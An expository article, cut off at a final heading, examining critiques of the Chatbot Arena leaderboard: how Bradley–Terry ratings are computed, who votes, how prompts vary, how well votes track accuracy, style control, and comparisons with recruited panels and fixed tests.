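# Methodological critiques of Chatbot Arena: its voters, its prompts and the validity of its ratings

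## How Arena turns votes into ratings

Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by its visitors' votes. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two models whose names are hidden, and picks the better answer. Arena computes a score for each model from millions of these votes and publishes the scores as a leaderboard. Academics led by a group at the University of California, Berkeley, opened the site in April 2023 under the name Chatbot Arena, as a project of the research collective LMSYS. In September 2024 it moved to its own address, lmarena.ai; LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) gave independence and long-term growth as the reasons. The project became a company in April 2025 and took its present name in January 2026, saying it had outgrown the "LM", for "language model".

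Critics dispute how much a model's rank on this leaderboard means. Most of their objections concern a specific step between the visitor's prompt and the published rating.

### What a visitor does

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the founders' research paper, describes how each comparison, or "battle", works. Visitors ask whatever they like, in any language, and two anonymous models answer side by side. Visitors can vote for either answer, "tie" or "both are bad". If they can't decide, they can keep chatting with both models until they can. But conversations up to January 2024 averaged 1.3 turns, so at least 70% of them ended after a single answer from each model.

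Arena shows the models' names only after the vote. Visitors can also choose two models by name and compare them, but Arena excludes those votes from the rankings, according to its *FAQ*. Anyone can vote as often as they like, and the site draws a new pair each time. Chiang and colleagues filtered out conversations that contained the name of a model or its maker, because a model is no longer anonymous once its response identifies it.

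Arena asks visitors to compare two answers rather than grade them because, its founders argued, thousands of strangers will never share a grading scale, but each of them can say which of two answers they prefer. Most votes therefore don't show whether the chosen answer was good. A visitor who picks the left-hand answer may think it excellent or just better than a bad alternative. Only "both are bad" records a failure. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyses vote records in which 17.0% of votes are "both are bad" and 18.7% are ties. The remaining votes, about 64%, are decisive, meaning they are for one of the two answers.

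### Why the founders built it

In 2023 the usual way to compare language models was a fixed set of questions with known answers, such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Chiang and colleagues grant that such tests are cheap and repeatable, but they make three complaints. First, test questions leak into the text on which developers train their models, so a high score may reflect memorization. Second, multiple-choice questions miss the open-ended, back-and-forth way people use chatbots. Third, for many difficult tasks nobody can write down the one correct answer. Arena avoids the leak by using fresh prompts from live visitors, and it uses human preferences in place of an answer key. The founders gave up repeatability, because nobody can bring back the same visitors with the same prompts.

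*Chatbot Arena*, the launch post by Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), adds three more practical requirements. The system should handle many models even when some pairs have not met often enough, and it should place a new model after relatively few battles. It should also give a unique order, so that for any two models one can tell which ranks higher or whether they are tied. The single ranked list was therefore part of the specification, and the founders looked for a method that would produce one, rather than discovering in the votes that models fall into one order. Their first list covered nine models and was based on 4,700 votes, with LMSYS's own model, Vicuna, at the top.

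### The formula

Arena now uses the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It gives each competitor one score and derives every win probability from the difference between two scores. On Arena's published scale, where the score is called a rating, the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

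Put as odds, this is simpler: a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and every other gap follows from that.

| Rating gap | Odds for the higher model | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 20 | 1.12 to 1 | 53% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

Only the differences between models' ratings are meaningful. Arena could add 500 points to every model's rating without changing any prediction, so a rating of 1,500 is not a score on a fixed scale.

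Arena's software finds the ratings that make the recorded votes, taken together, most probable. This lets it compare two models that have never been paired in a battle. Suppose that A beats B at odds of two to one and that B beats C at the same odds. Each step is worth about 120 points, so A is rated about 240 points above C, and the formula predicts that A would beat C at odds of four to one, or 80% of the time. This is how a few thousand votes can place a new model among hundreds of others. The method assumes that preferences combine in this way, which may not hold for actual voters.

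The formula doesn't allow for votes without a winner, so these count as half a win for each side. *RSI Arena* (2026), a research project that runs its own voting site and fits its ratings in Arena's manner, applies this rule to both "tie" and "both are bad" votes. Two equally good answers therefore have the same effect on the ratings as two equally bad ones. The rule also means that a 64% win rate, which corresponds to a 100-point lead, includes half of the undecided votes. If 36% of the votes between two models have no winner, which is the overall share in the records above, a 100-point lead amounts to 46 wins, 18 losses and 36 undecided votes in every hundred. A 20-point lead amounts to 35 wins and 29 losses, with the same number undecided.

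The other refinement is style control, the leaderboard's default view since May 2025. People tend to prefer long and heavily formatted answers, so this version of the rating adds terms for length and formatting to the formula to separate their effect on votes from that of the model's other qualities. The win rates in the table then apply to answers that do not differ in style.

### From Elo to Bradley–Terry

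The site began with a different method, the Elo system, which chess federations have used for more than 60 years. Elo uses the same curve to predict a result, but it updates the ratings after every game. The winner gains a fixed constant multiplied by one minus its forecast chance of winning, and the loser drops by the same amount. With the constant at 10, a model with a 36% chance of winning gains 6.4 points if it wins, while one with a 64% chance gains 3.6.

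Elo suits chess players, who improve and decline, because it gives recent games more weight than old ones. LMSYS's December 2023 update, *Chatbot Arena*, explains why it suited AI models badly. Most models do not change after release, so there is no reason to give recent votes more weight. LMSYS also had the complete record of votes and did not need a method that works game by game. The Elo ratings varied considerably with the order of the votes. LMSYS had at first dealt with this by shuffling the votes into 1,000 random orders and computing the ratings for each, which steadied the scores but produced margins of error that were too wide. The order of the votes does not affect Bradley–Terry ratings.

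The switch left average ratings very similar and the ranking almost unchanged, but it improved the estimate of uncertainty. The new method depends more on the assumption that a model stays the same. LMSYS acknowledged that companies can alter a hosted model without notice, so it began to list dated versions of such models separately.

### What the confidence intervals cover

Each rating comes with a 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in which votes came in and narrows as votes accumulate. The worked example for *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source ranking code, fits ratings to about 140,000 votes. It rates Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1,124, with an interval from 1,118 to 1,131, and an earlier preview of the same model at 1,098, with a wider interval from 1,082 to 1,114.

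Chiang and colleagues use these intervals to rank models. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. In the Arena-Rank example, only Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first, and the next five models share rank 2, although their ratings differ by up to 23 points. Readers who order those five by rating alone will see differences in rank that the votes do not establish.

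The interval estimates the score a model would get from an unlimited number of votes by the same kind of visitors, with the same kind of prompts. Chiang and colleagues found in simulations that their intervals contain the true score about as often as they should, but they generated the simulated votes from the Bradley–Terry formula itself. For real votes, which may not follow the formula, they chose a type of interval that stays valid regardless. That guarantee applies only to the best-fitting single score for each model, which can still be a poor guide to how two particular models fare against each other.

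The confidence interval also doesn't account for a biased sample. If Arena's visitors differ from the people whose preferences we want to measure, collecting more votes will narrow the interval but won't correct the resulting error in the rating.

LMSYS ran into a version of this problem in the same December 2023 update. Once it had separated two versions of GPT-4, the one from March 2023 had a rating of 1,201 and the one from June had 1,152, a gap that predicts a 57% win rate for the older version. But OpenAI had replaced the older version in late June, so the two had largely faced different visitors and different opponents, and LMSYS listed both differences as possible explanations. Confidence intervals could not show whether voters actually preferred the older version. LMSYS instead tested it by putting it back online, and after 1,000 new votes it was still performing well. This result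 is reassuring, but it covers only one pair of models and required a deliberate experiment.

### How large Arena has become

The Text leaderboard, which ranks models at everyday chat, covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes on 22 November 2026, according to Arena (2026). Arena also runs leaderboards for images, video, web development, search and other uses. In *$100M in eight months*, a mid-2026 letter, Arena's chief executive and co-founder Angelopoulos reports more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors across the whole platform. That is roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations, partly because some parts of the site have no voting.

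Constantin (2026) says in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major AI lab uses the leaderboard. The labs are also among Arena's customers. Arena earns its money by selling evaluations based on visitors' feedback to businesses and to the developers whose models it ranks, and these sales had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by the time of the letter. Arena's *How It Works* tells visitors that some of their feedback goes to developers to help them build better models. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors put in another $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January. Angelopoulos describes the platform as free and independent. It is free to visitors, but the company has a large stake in people believing that its ratings are sound.

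### What a reader infers from a rating

The differences at the top of the Text leaderboard are small. On 22 November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, seven more than the runner-up, which corresponds to a win rate of 51%. The tenth model had 1,501 points, which gives the leader a 54% win rate against it under the rating formula. A modest distortion anywhere in the procedure could therefore reorder the models between them.

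A 20-point lead for Gemini 4 Carbon over Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 would mean that Arena's visitors, using their own prompts, prefer Gemini's answers about 53% of the time, with undecided votes split evenly. Concluding that Gemini would serve a particular reader better takes four further inferences, each of which can fail separately. For example, voters may overlook a wrong answer even if they are perfectly representative, or may judge every answer correctly but ask questions that don't reflect the reader's needs.

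- The voters stand for users. Chiang and colleagues themselves expected the site to attract mainly hobbyists and researchers.
- The prompts stand for use. What people type into a free chat page, perhaps to see what a new model can do, would have to resemble what they and others need from a model at work or in a finished product.
- Votes track answer quality. The founders had graduate students recheck a small sample of votes, with fairly good agreement, but a visitor can only penalise the mistakes that he or she notices.
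- One number summarises the votes. A single score per model fixes how often any model should beat any other, as Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, point out, and the recorded votes may or may not comply.

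## What the vote records show about voters and prompts

In LMSYS's 2024 research paper, Arena's founders wrote that they expected its users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, because such people are eager to try the latest models. They warned that this could bias the sample, but had no survey to support their expectation. Singh, Nan and colleagues later wrote in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the user base leans towards developers, but they offered no data on users either. Several of them work at Cohere, which submits its own models to Arena.

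### Who casts the votes

In August 2024 LMSYS published a log of about 1.8 million battles. Each entry records the two models, the vote, the time, the prompt's language and length, and a scrambled code made from the voter's network address. The log has no information about voters' ages, jobs or expertise. A code does not always stand for one person, since colleagues in an office may share an address and one visitor may vote from both home and work.

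In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu used these codes to follow voters. The most active 1% of codes cast 22% of the votes in the study, or several dozen votes each, compared with about two and a half for each of the rest. A few thousand frequent visitors therefore have a large influence on the ratings. They would change the order of the models only if their tastes differ from other people's, which the study did not test.

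Researchers can do less with newer data. Arena (2025) released 140,000 conversations from April to July of that year, and the key fields it lists include a session number but no voter code. A session number links the votes within one continuous conversation but can't show whether two conversations came from the same visitor.

Some indirect evidence supports the founders' forecast. The founders saw votes spike whenever they added models or updated the leaderboard. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* found that in the week of 8 August 2024, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, many visitors asked how many r's there are in "strawberry", a question language models are known to get wrong. Someone who needs help with an email has no reason to wait for a model release, so at least some voters come to test models, though neither observation shows how many.

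### Stricter verdicts, stable choices

A group of enthusiasts could still give consistent measurements if its judgments stayed the same over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested this by checking whether verdicts on the same pair of models changed across 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used models that had not themselves changed, which were either dated versions that companies promise not to alter or models with fixed, public weights.

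For a given pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average share of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024. The share rose for every pair, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Newcomers became stricter over time, even on their first recorded vote, but the people who stayed did too, so turnover alone does not explain the rise. Among 24,508 codes that appear in the log over at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month. Harder prompts explain little of the rise. It was still 1.63 points a month after adjusting for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty, and 1.30 points on easy English prompts alone. These adjustments are coarse because the log contains labels for the prompts but not their text.

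Choices between the two answers were much steadier than the share of "both are bad" votes. In 2024 the stronger model won 66.5% of decisive votes, with no upward or downward trend. Within the margin of error, any change over seven months was at most 1.9 points in either direction, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share was less steady in the 2023 data. It fell in the first months, when the site had few votes and few models, and from December onward it stayed four to six points below its starting level.

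This difference probably arises because voters can pick the better of two answers by comparing them directly, but to reject both they must use a standard held in memory, which can rise as better models become familiar. Judged by rejections alone, 17 of the 18 unchanged models with enough votes would have seemed to get worse. The same shift in rejections hid real progress, as voters rejected both answers about as often at the end (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%), although by the ratings an average model from August 2024 would score about 78% against one from May 2023.

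This supports the founders' decision to ask for comparisons, but it is better evidence for the order of the models than for the distances between them. A "both are bad" vote counts as half a win for each side, so voters who reject both answers more often bring every pair closer to a draw. Suppose decisive votes fall from 70% to 56% of the total, roughly the change seen in 2024. Even if the stronger of two models still wins 66.5% of those votes, its lead shrinks from about 82 rating points to 65.

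Voters' preferences can be consistent and still differ from those of other groups. To test for such differences, researchers need to know the voters' backgrounds, as they do with the recruited HUMAINE panel.

### How varied the prompts are

The founders used software that groups texts by meaning to check that visitors ask about many things. It found 600 topics, from poetry to medical questions, and the largest held only about 1% of the prompts. The mix of topics could still be unrepresentative, and the founders warned that prompts from a chat page may differ from those that models receive in finished products or specialist work.

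The number of topics also depends on how the software is set up. In *Arena Explorer*, Tang, Angelopoulos and Chiang sorted about 52,000 English prompts from mid-2024 into broader groups. The largest were programming, creative writing, and puzzles and mathematics. When they used a different method to represent the text in a smaller sample, the software put prompts about AI in their own group instead of with programming. A fair comparison with everyday use of ChatGPT or Claude would require sorting both sets of prompts the same way.

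The proportions matter because the gap between two models varies greatly by topic. The founders compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b, an open model from Meta, on 30 prompts from each of several topics. Another AI model, GPT-4 Turbo, judged the answers, so these results do not come from visitors' votes. The last column below converts each win rate into the rating gap that would produce it.

| Topic | GPT-4's win rate | Equivalent rating gap |
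|---|---|---|
| Game programming in Python | 97% | about 585 |
| Multi-threading in C and C++ | 87% | about 325 |
| Database queries | 73% | about 175 |
| Poetry | 67% | about 120 |
| Travel planning | 58% | about 60 |
| Film recommendations | 53% | about 25 |

Thirty prompts per topic give only rough estimates, and the film result is compatible with no difference between the two models. The contrast between the top and bottom topics is still far too large to be chance. If visitors asked only for film recommendations, Arena would rate the two models as nearly equal. The overall gap is a kind of average over topics, weighted by how often visitors raise each one.

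### How the prompt mix changes

Those weights have changed over time. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% between April 2023 and December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, but fell back to 6.2% by January 2025. Being weak in Russian would have lowered a model's rating only a little in 2023, but considerably more at the end of 2024.

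Many prompts also repeat. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-question conversations that Arena sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates cut the number of prompts by 20% on average, and 7.3% of December's prompts appeared again word for word in January. They argue that a developer with access to one month's prompts can prepare for the next month's.

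A more reassuring analysis by Arena, published the same month, found that about 75% of each day's prompts had no close match on any earlier day. This figure can't be compared directly with those from Singh and colleagues, because it uses a looser definition of a match but excludes repeats within a day. Arena attributed many of the repeats to greetings, stock test questions like the one about "strawberry", and visitors who put the same question to several pairs of models in a row.

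These repeated prompts affect the ratings in different ways. A visitor who tries one question on five pairs of models is running a reasonable test, though that question then counts five times. Greetings reveal almost nothing about a model, and Arena limits their influence. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) reports that in May 2024 Arena capped the most common prompts at 25 occurrences each, which removed about 8.6% of votes. Stock test questions are more worrying because developers also know them.

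To see how much preparation might help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from Arena. They tested each against a Llama model on 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate rose with the share of Arena data, from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9% for the version with the most Arena data. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge is not Arena. That is a fair objection to treating the result as a gain in Arena ratings. The experiment still suggests that models can learn the kind of question Arena's visitors ask. MMLU is a poor check on whether the gain carries over to other conversations, since it does not test conversation. LMArena's reply did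 not address the findings on languages and duplicates.

The site's design also affects the mix of prompts. Singh and colleagues point out that Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 words of English. This kept out long contracts, reports and large pieces of code, which some people use chatbots to read. By March 2026 Arena had a separate leaderboard for document analysis, but votes there do not make up for the long prompts missing from the Text ranking.

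Since May 2025 visitors have also been able to ask a follow-up question after voting. Arena then draws two new models and shows both of them the answer that won the previous round. About 30% of the votes in the 2025 release came from these later rounds. Including them lowered the scores of all Google's Gemini models and raised that of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance dropped much less in the second round if the earlier answer had also come from a Gemini model. These votes therefore partly measure how well a model continues from another model's work.

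### Arena's rankings for harder prompts

Arena has mainly responded to complaints about the prompt mix by publishing extra rankings, each computed from a subset of the battles. One early reason was the surprisingly strong performance of Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024. LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024) showed that Llama 3's win rate against other top models fell quickly as prompts became more demanding.

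The Hard Prompts ranking followed that May. Li and colleagues had an AI model check more than a million prompts against seven criteria: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. A prompt that met at least six counted as hard, and about 20% did. "Hello" meets none, while a request for a hydroponic lettuce feed with exact quantities meets six. The AI model only sorts the prompts, and visitors' votes still decide which answer wins. The smallest Llama 3 model was level with an early GPT-4 on English prompts overall but ranked much lower on the hard ones.

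By mid-2025, Arena classified about a third of prompts as hard. Some apparent changes in the mix of prompts come from how Arena sorts them. The share labelled "instruction following" dropped largely because Arena had switched to a different AI model for sorting, which applied the label more strictly. Sorting errors can also make a ranking less accurate. Li, Chiang and colleagues, in *Chatbot Arena Categories*, tested the sorter for creative writing against labels from another AI model. The sorter found 96.6% of the prompts labelled creative, but a third of the prompts it selected did not have that label.

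The same post reports that the rankings for different categories agree fairly well, so a model near the top in coding is usually near the top elsewhere. The disagreements matter most to readers choosing between close competitors. In November 2025 Arena added an Expert ranking, which it describes as covering only the hardest prompts from expert users. Arena's *Studying the Frontier* compared it with the general ranking for 139 models. In the general ranking, xAI's Grok 4.1 led Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by 1,465 points to 1,460, but on expert prompts Opus led by 1,545 to 1,440. Opus's expected win rate against Grok was therefore 49% in the general ranking and 65% in the expert one.

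On expert prompts, models that reason at length before answering gained a median of 15 points, while the others lost a median of 9. The overall ranking therefore understates some differences that matter to people with difficult questions. Arena has also released the full history of its leaderboards, which it says covers dozens of categories, so outsiders can check how often the order changes in this way.

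These rankings let readers choose the prompts closest to their own needs, which largely answers the complaint about the mix of prompts. They do less to address concerns about the voters. Arena (2026) says on a help page that the Expert ranking uses prompts "created by expert contributors", but doesn't explain how it recognises an expert. The occupational rankings use prompts "associated with specific professions", which describes the subject of the prompt and not the person asking. A patient's question about a blood test could fit a medical category, so the patient would decide which answer was better.

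Professionals seem to ask harder questions in their own fields. Scale Labs, a commercial competitor that knows its users' occupations, rated 50.7% of legal professionals' prompts about law and 61.2% of medical professionals' prompts about medicine as highly difficult. It used its own difficulty scale, so these figures can't be compared with Arena's one third. Answers to harder questions are also harder for voters to judge, because a mistake in a legal or medical answer is easy to miss without the relevant training.

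## Comparisons with recruited panels, experts and fixed tests

Arena's vote records can't show whether a different group of people would have ranked the models differently. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports on HUMAINE, a rival ranking based on the preferences of people whose age, ethnicity and politics the researchers knew. All three researchers work for Prolific, which recruits paid participants for research, so they have a commercial interest in finding fault with unpaid, anonymous voters.

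### A panel with known backgrounds

HUMAINE recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. Participants chose their own topic and chatted with two anonymous models at once for at least three turns. They then picked an overall winner and compared the models on four narrower qualities, such as task performance and trustworthiness. The researchers weighted the results to match census data.

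Participants' preferences varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic ones. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people over 55, it came fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain.

Some of this movement is probably due to chance. Each of the 22 groups supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or fewer than 200 per model on average, and many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But the researchers recruited similar numbers for every group, so chance should have moved the ranks about as much for ethnicity and politics as for age. The shifts for age were about twice as large, which chance doesn't easily explain. If Arena's voters are mostly young, its ranking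 probably favours some models that older people like less.

The two rankings seem to agree on a winner. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first both in HUMAINE, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models, and in the worked example for Arena's ranking code. Gemini did especially well with older participants in HUMAINE, so its lead there did not depend on young enthusiasts.

Where the rankings differ, HUMAINE can't show which feature of Arena is responsible, because it changed several at once. Its participants were paid, had longer conversations and asked about different things. About 72% of their conversations were requests for information and only 2.4% for technical help, whereas programming is one of the largest topics on Arena. Weighting by age, ethnicity and politics also doesn't make the panel typical in other ways. People who sign up for online studies may be more comfortable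 with technology than other people their age.

### Voting after a single answer

Petrova and colleagues also object that Arena's voters decide after too little interaction. The median HUMAINE conversation had six turns, while Arena's early conversations averaged 1.3. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, updated in November 2026, still tells visitors to vote once they have seen both models' responses to their prompt, though they can send follow-up prompts.

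The objection is plausible because one answer may be enough to judge a film recommendation, but it can't show whether a model remembers an earlier instruction or recovers after misunderstanding a question. HUMAINE doesn't show how much this affects the ranking, since participants could not vote before the third turn and there are no earlier votes to compare with the later ones.

HUMAINE's separate questions show what a single overall vote can hide. Magistral came second for smooth interaction, seventh for task performance and twelfth for trust, ethics and safety. Participants called the overall comparison a tie only 10% of the time, but they saw no difference in trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons. Ordinary conversations may rarely give a model the chance to behave badly. A clear preference for one chatbot is therefore weak evidence that it is safer. Arena's founders acknowledged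 in their 2024 paper that they had measured helpfulness and overlooked safety.

### How often experts agree with the crowd

The founders tested the quality of votes by asking Berkeley graduate students to judge a sample of battles that users had already voted on. LMSYS took 160 random battles between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13b, as well as battles between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The students, whom the paper calls experts, didn't know which model wrote which answer. They checked facts with search engines and spent three to five minutes on each battle. They agreed with the original voters 72.8% to 83.1% of the time and with each other 79.4% to 89.8%. The founders concluded that the votes were of decent quality.

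Much of this agreement could arise by chance, because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the battles whoever judged them. The original voters preferred it to Llama in 81.2% of battles, and Expert 1 did so in 89.4%. Two people choosing at random with those probabilities would both pick GPT-4-Turbo 72.6% of the time and both pick Llama 2.0% of the time, so they would agree in about 75% of battles. The voters and Expert 1 actually agreed in 72.8%. The table shows the same calculation, which ignores ties, for each pair of judges.

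| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Judges | Actual agreement | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b | Crowd and Expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% |
| Llama-2-13b | Crowd and Expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% |
| Llama-2-13b | Expert 1 and Expert 2 | 89.8% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Crowd and Expert 1 | 73.8% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Crowd and Expert 2 | 83.1% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Expert 1 and Expert 2 | 79.4% | 76% |

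With so few battles, luck can move any of these figures by seven points or more. Only two of the six results are clearly above chance, and one of those measures agreement between the experts. The chance figures would be somewhat lower if many of the verdicts were ties. Even so, the check is only weak evidence of how well Arena's voters judge. Battles between evenly matched models would have been a much better test, because random choices would then agree only half the time.

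In the same check, both experts preferred GPT-4-Turbo to each opponent more often than the crowd did. The crowd gave it an 81.2% win rate against Llama, which corresponds to a lead of about 255 rating points, while Expert 1's 89.4% corresponds to about 370. LMSYS attributed most of the crowd's extra disagreement to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

If voters make such mistakes at random, every win rate moves towards 50%. The gaps between models shrink, but their order stays the same. The order could change only if voters' mistakes consistently favour particular models, such as those that write long, confident answers.

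### Which errors voters forgive

*Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Scoring accuracy separately from other qualities made AI judges considerably better at assessing facts, but it did not significantly improve the crowd's evaluations. Asking Arena's visitors to pay more attention to accuracy might therefore achieve little.

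Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one battle, the winning answer stated that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The losing answer correctly stated that the sizes differ. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117.

The cake pan example is a clear mistake, but the 52% is hard to interpret. Random votes would disagree with a careful grader about half the time, yet random voting could not have given the stronger model a steady 66.5% of decisive votes, as Arena's visitors did in 2024. Surge may have picked disputed battles, or counted it as a disagreement when its graders saw a tie and the voter didn't. It doesn't say how it chose the votes, how many people graded them or how often those people agreed with each other. Surge sells expert labelling, and its post argues that unpaid volunteers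 can't do this work.

The best evidence that votes miss factual errors is an audit that Arena itself published in July 2026, covering about 130,000 battles from its Text leaderboard. Software extracted 1.3 million checkable claims from the answers, and AI agents looked them up on the web. About 87% of the claims were true. Answers contained five claims on average, so there were roughly two false claims for every three answers.

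Arena then rated the models on accuracy alone and found only a weak positive correlation with the ratings from votes. It called the two measures "largely orthogonal", meaning that a model's rating on one does little to predict its rating on the other. As Arena gave accuracy more weight, OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models rose or held steady, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or held steady. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. The errors that voters overlook therefore affect some companies' models more than others'.

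Voters may still care about the truth. Arena's accuracy rating never penalises a model for making no claims, so a model that refuses to answer can look perfectly accurate. Voters reasonably prefer a useful answer with a small error to a refusal. Arena now offers a combined ranking that gives accuracy a weight of 25%, but at launch readers had to switch it on.

### Separating style from content

Style control addresses the same worry indirectly, by adjusting for features that might make a poor answer look good. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced it in August 2024. They added a style term to the rating formula:

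P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rating gap + style effect) / 400))

The rating gap is A's rating minus B's. The style effect depends on how the two answers differ in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. The software uses all the battles to jointly estimate the models' ratings and how much each feature helps an answer win.

For each feature, the software divides the difference between the two answers by their total, so lengths of 500 and 520 tokens (the word fragments that models process) count as nearly equal, while lengths of 20 and 40 count as very different. If A's answers are always three times as long as B's, the difference is 0.5 on this scale. If each full unit is worth 100 rating points, length accounts for 50 points. Winning 64% of the votes would then give A a 100-point lead before the adjustment and a 50-point lead after it, so A would be expected to win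 57% of battles with answers of equal length.

Length mattered far more than formatting. After the adjustment, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first. This fits a complaint by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher. The Decoder reports that he had found Claude 3.5 one of the best models for everyday use, although Arena ranked it much lower.

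Length can reflect quality as well as style. A model that explains its reasoning step by step writes a longer and often better answer, and style control then removes some of the credit the explanation deserves. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and propose randomised experiments to separate style from quality. Meanwhile, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Arena researchers Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emojis and emotional tone to the list of style features.

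Better-educated voters also tend to prefer longer answers, so the preference is clearly not peculiar to Arena's voters. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a competing ranking whose voters are verified users of Scale's own chat application. Of these users, 88.6% have a college degree and 56.6% have an advanced or professional one. They compare answers during their ordinary conversations, and one answer comes from the model they are already using. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won only 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These users may have valued the extra content.

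The top of Scale's ranking also depended partly on which features its statisticians regarded as style and adjusted for. Before any adjustment, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first, as it did in HUMAINE. Adjusting the same votes for length alone moved it to fourth and put GPT-5 Chat and Claude Opus 4.1 in a tie for first. Scale also adjusted for loading time, because its users tended to prefer answers that took longer to appear. That lowered the ranks of several models that reason before answering. With all the adjustments, GPT-5 Chat was first.

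### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta showed how far a company could tailor a model to Arena's voters. It entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customised for human preference, but released a different version to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, added the released version to the site and changed its policies. The released version performed significantly worse, according to The Decoder.

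Critics treat the case as proof that style wins votes. Surge AI describes the experimental model answering a question about the time with bulleted options, bold text and emojis. The two versions may also have differed in substance, so the drop in rating doesn't measure the effect of style alone. The case does establish that readers could not assume the model on the leaderboard was the one available for download.

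Arena defends tuning for preference in general, arguing that it is good if testing on the site helps companies make models that millions of people like better. This argument seems right for a chatbot's tone and layout. It is less convincing for accuracy, because Arena's own audit found little relation between votes and factual accuracy.

### Agreement with fixed tests

A fixed test with an answer key doesn't rely on voters to notice mistakes. Rankings from such tests can differ sharply from human preferences. Petrova and colleagues note that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the clear favourite of their panel, ranked only 13th on HELM, a collection of fixed tests from Stanford University. They see this as a gap between technical accuracy and what people like. The difference could equally reflect the tasks, since few of their participants asked for the kind of technical work that fixed tests often contain.

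Other tests agree closely with Arena, partly because they were designed to. Arena's developers built Arena-Hard from 500 difficult prompts that visitors had submitted, and used an AI model as the judge. They reported a 98.6% correlation between its ranking and Arena's. But a correlation across many models mostly reflects the easy distinctions between strong and weak ones.

A test can agree almost perfectly with Arena overall and still put the leading models in a quite different order. Suppose Arena's ratings have a standard deviation of 100 points across all models, and a test's scores have a correlation of 0.986 with them. Predictions of a model's rating from its test score would still typically be wrong by about 17 points. On 22 November 2026, only 26 points separated the first and tenth models on the Text leaderboard.

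A high correlation between two measures across existing models also doesn't guarantee that a model trained to do well on one will improve on the other. This matters for the Cohere-led training experiment described earlier, which used Arena-Hard to measure the benefit of training on Arena data. LMArena objected that no human had voted on the answers.

Research on AI judges partly supports that objection. Feuer et al. (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found that AI judges put style ahead of factuality and safety, and that their preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of knowledge, safety or instruction-following. Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do. The model in the training experiment may therefore have learned the AI judge's preferences as well as, or instead of, those of Arena's visitors. A trial with human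 voters would be needed to distinguish these possibilities.

### Measuring completed work

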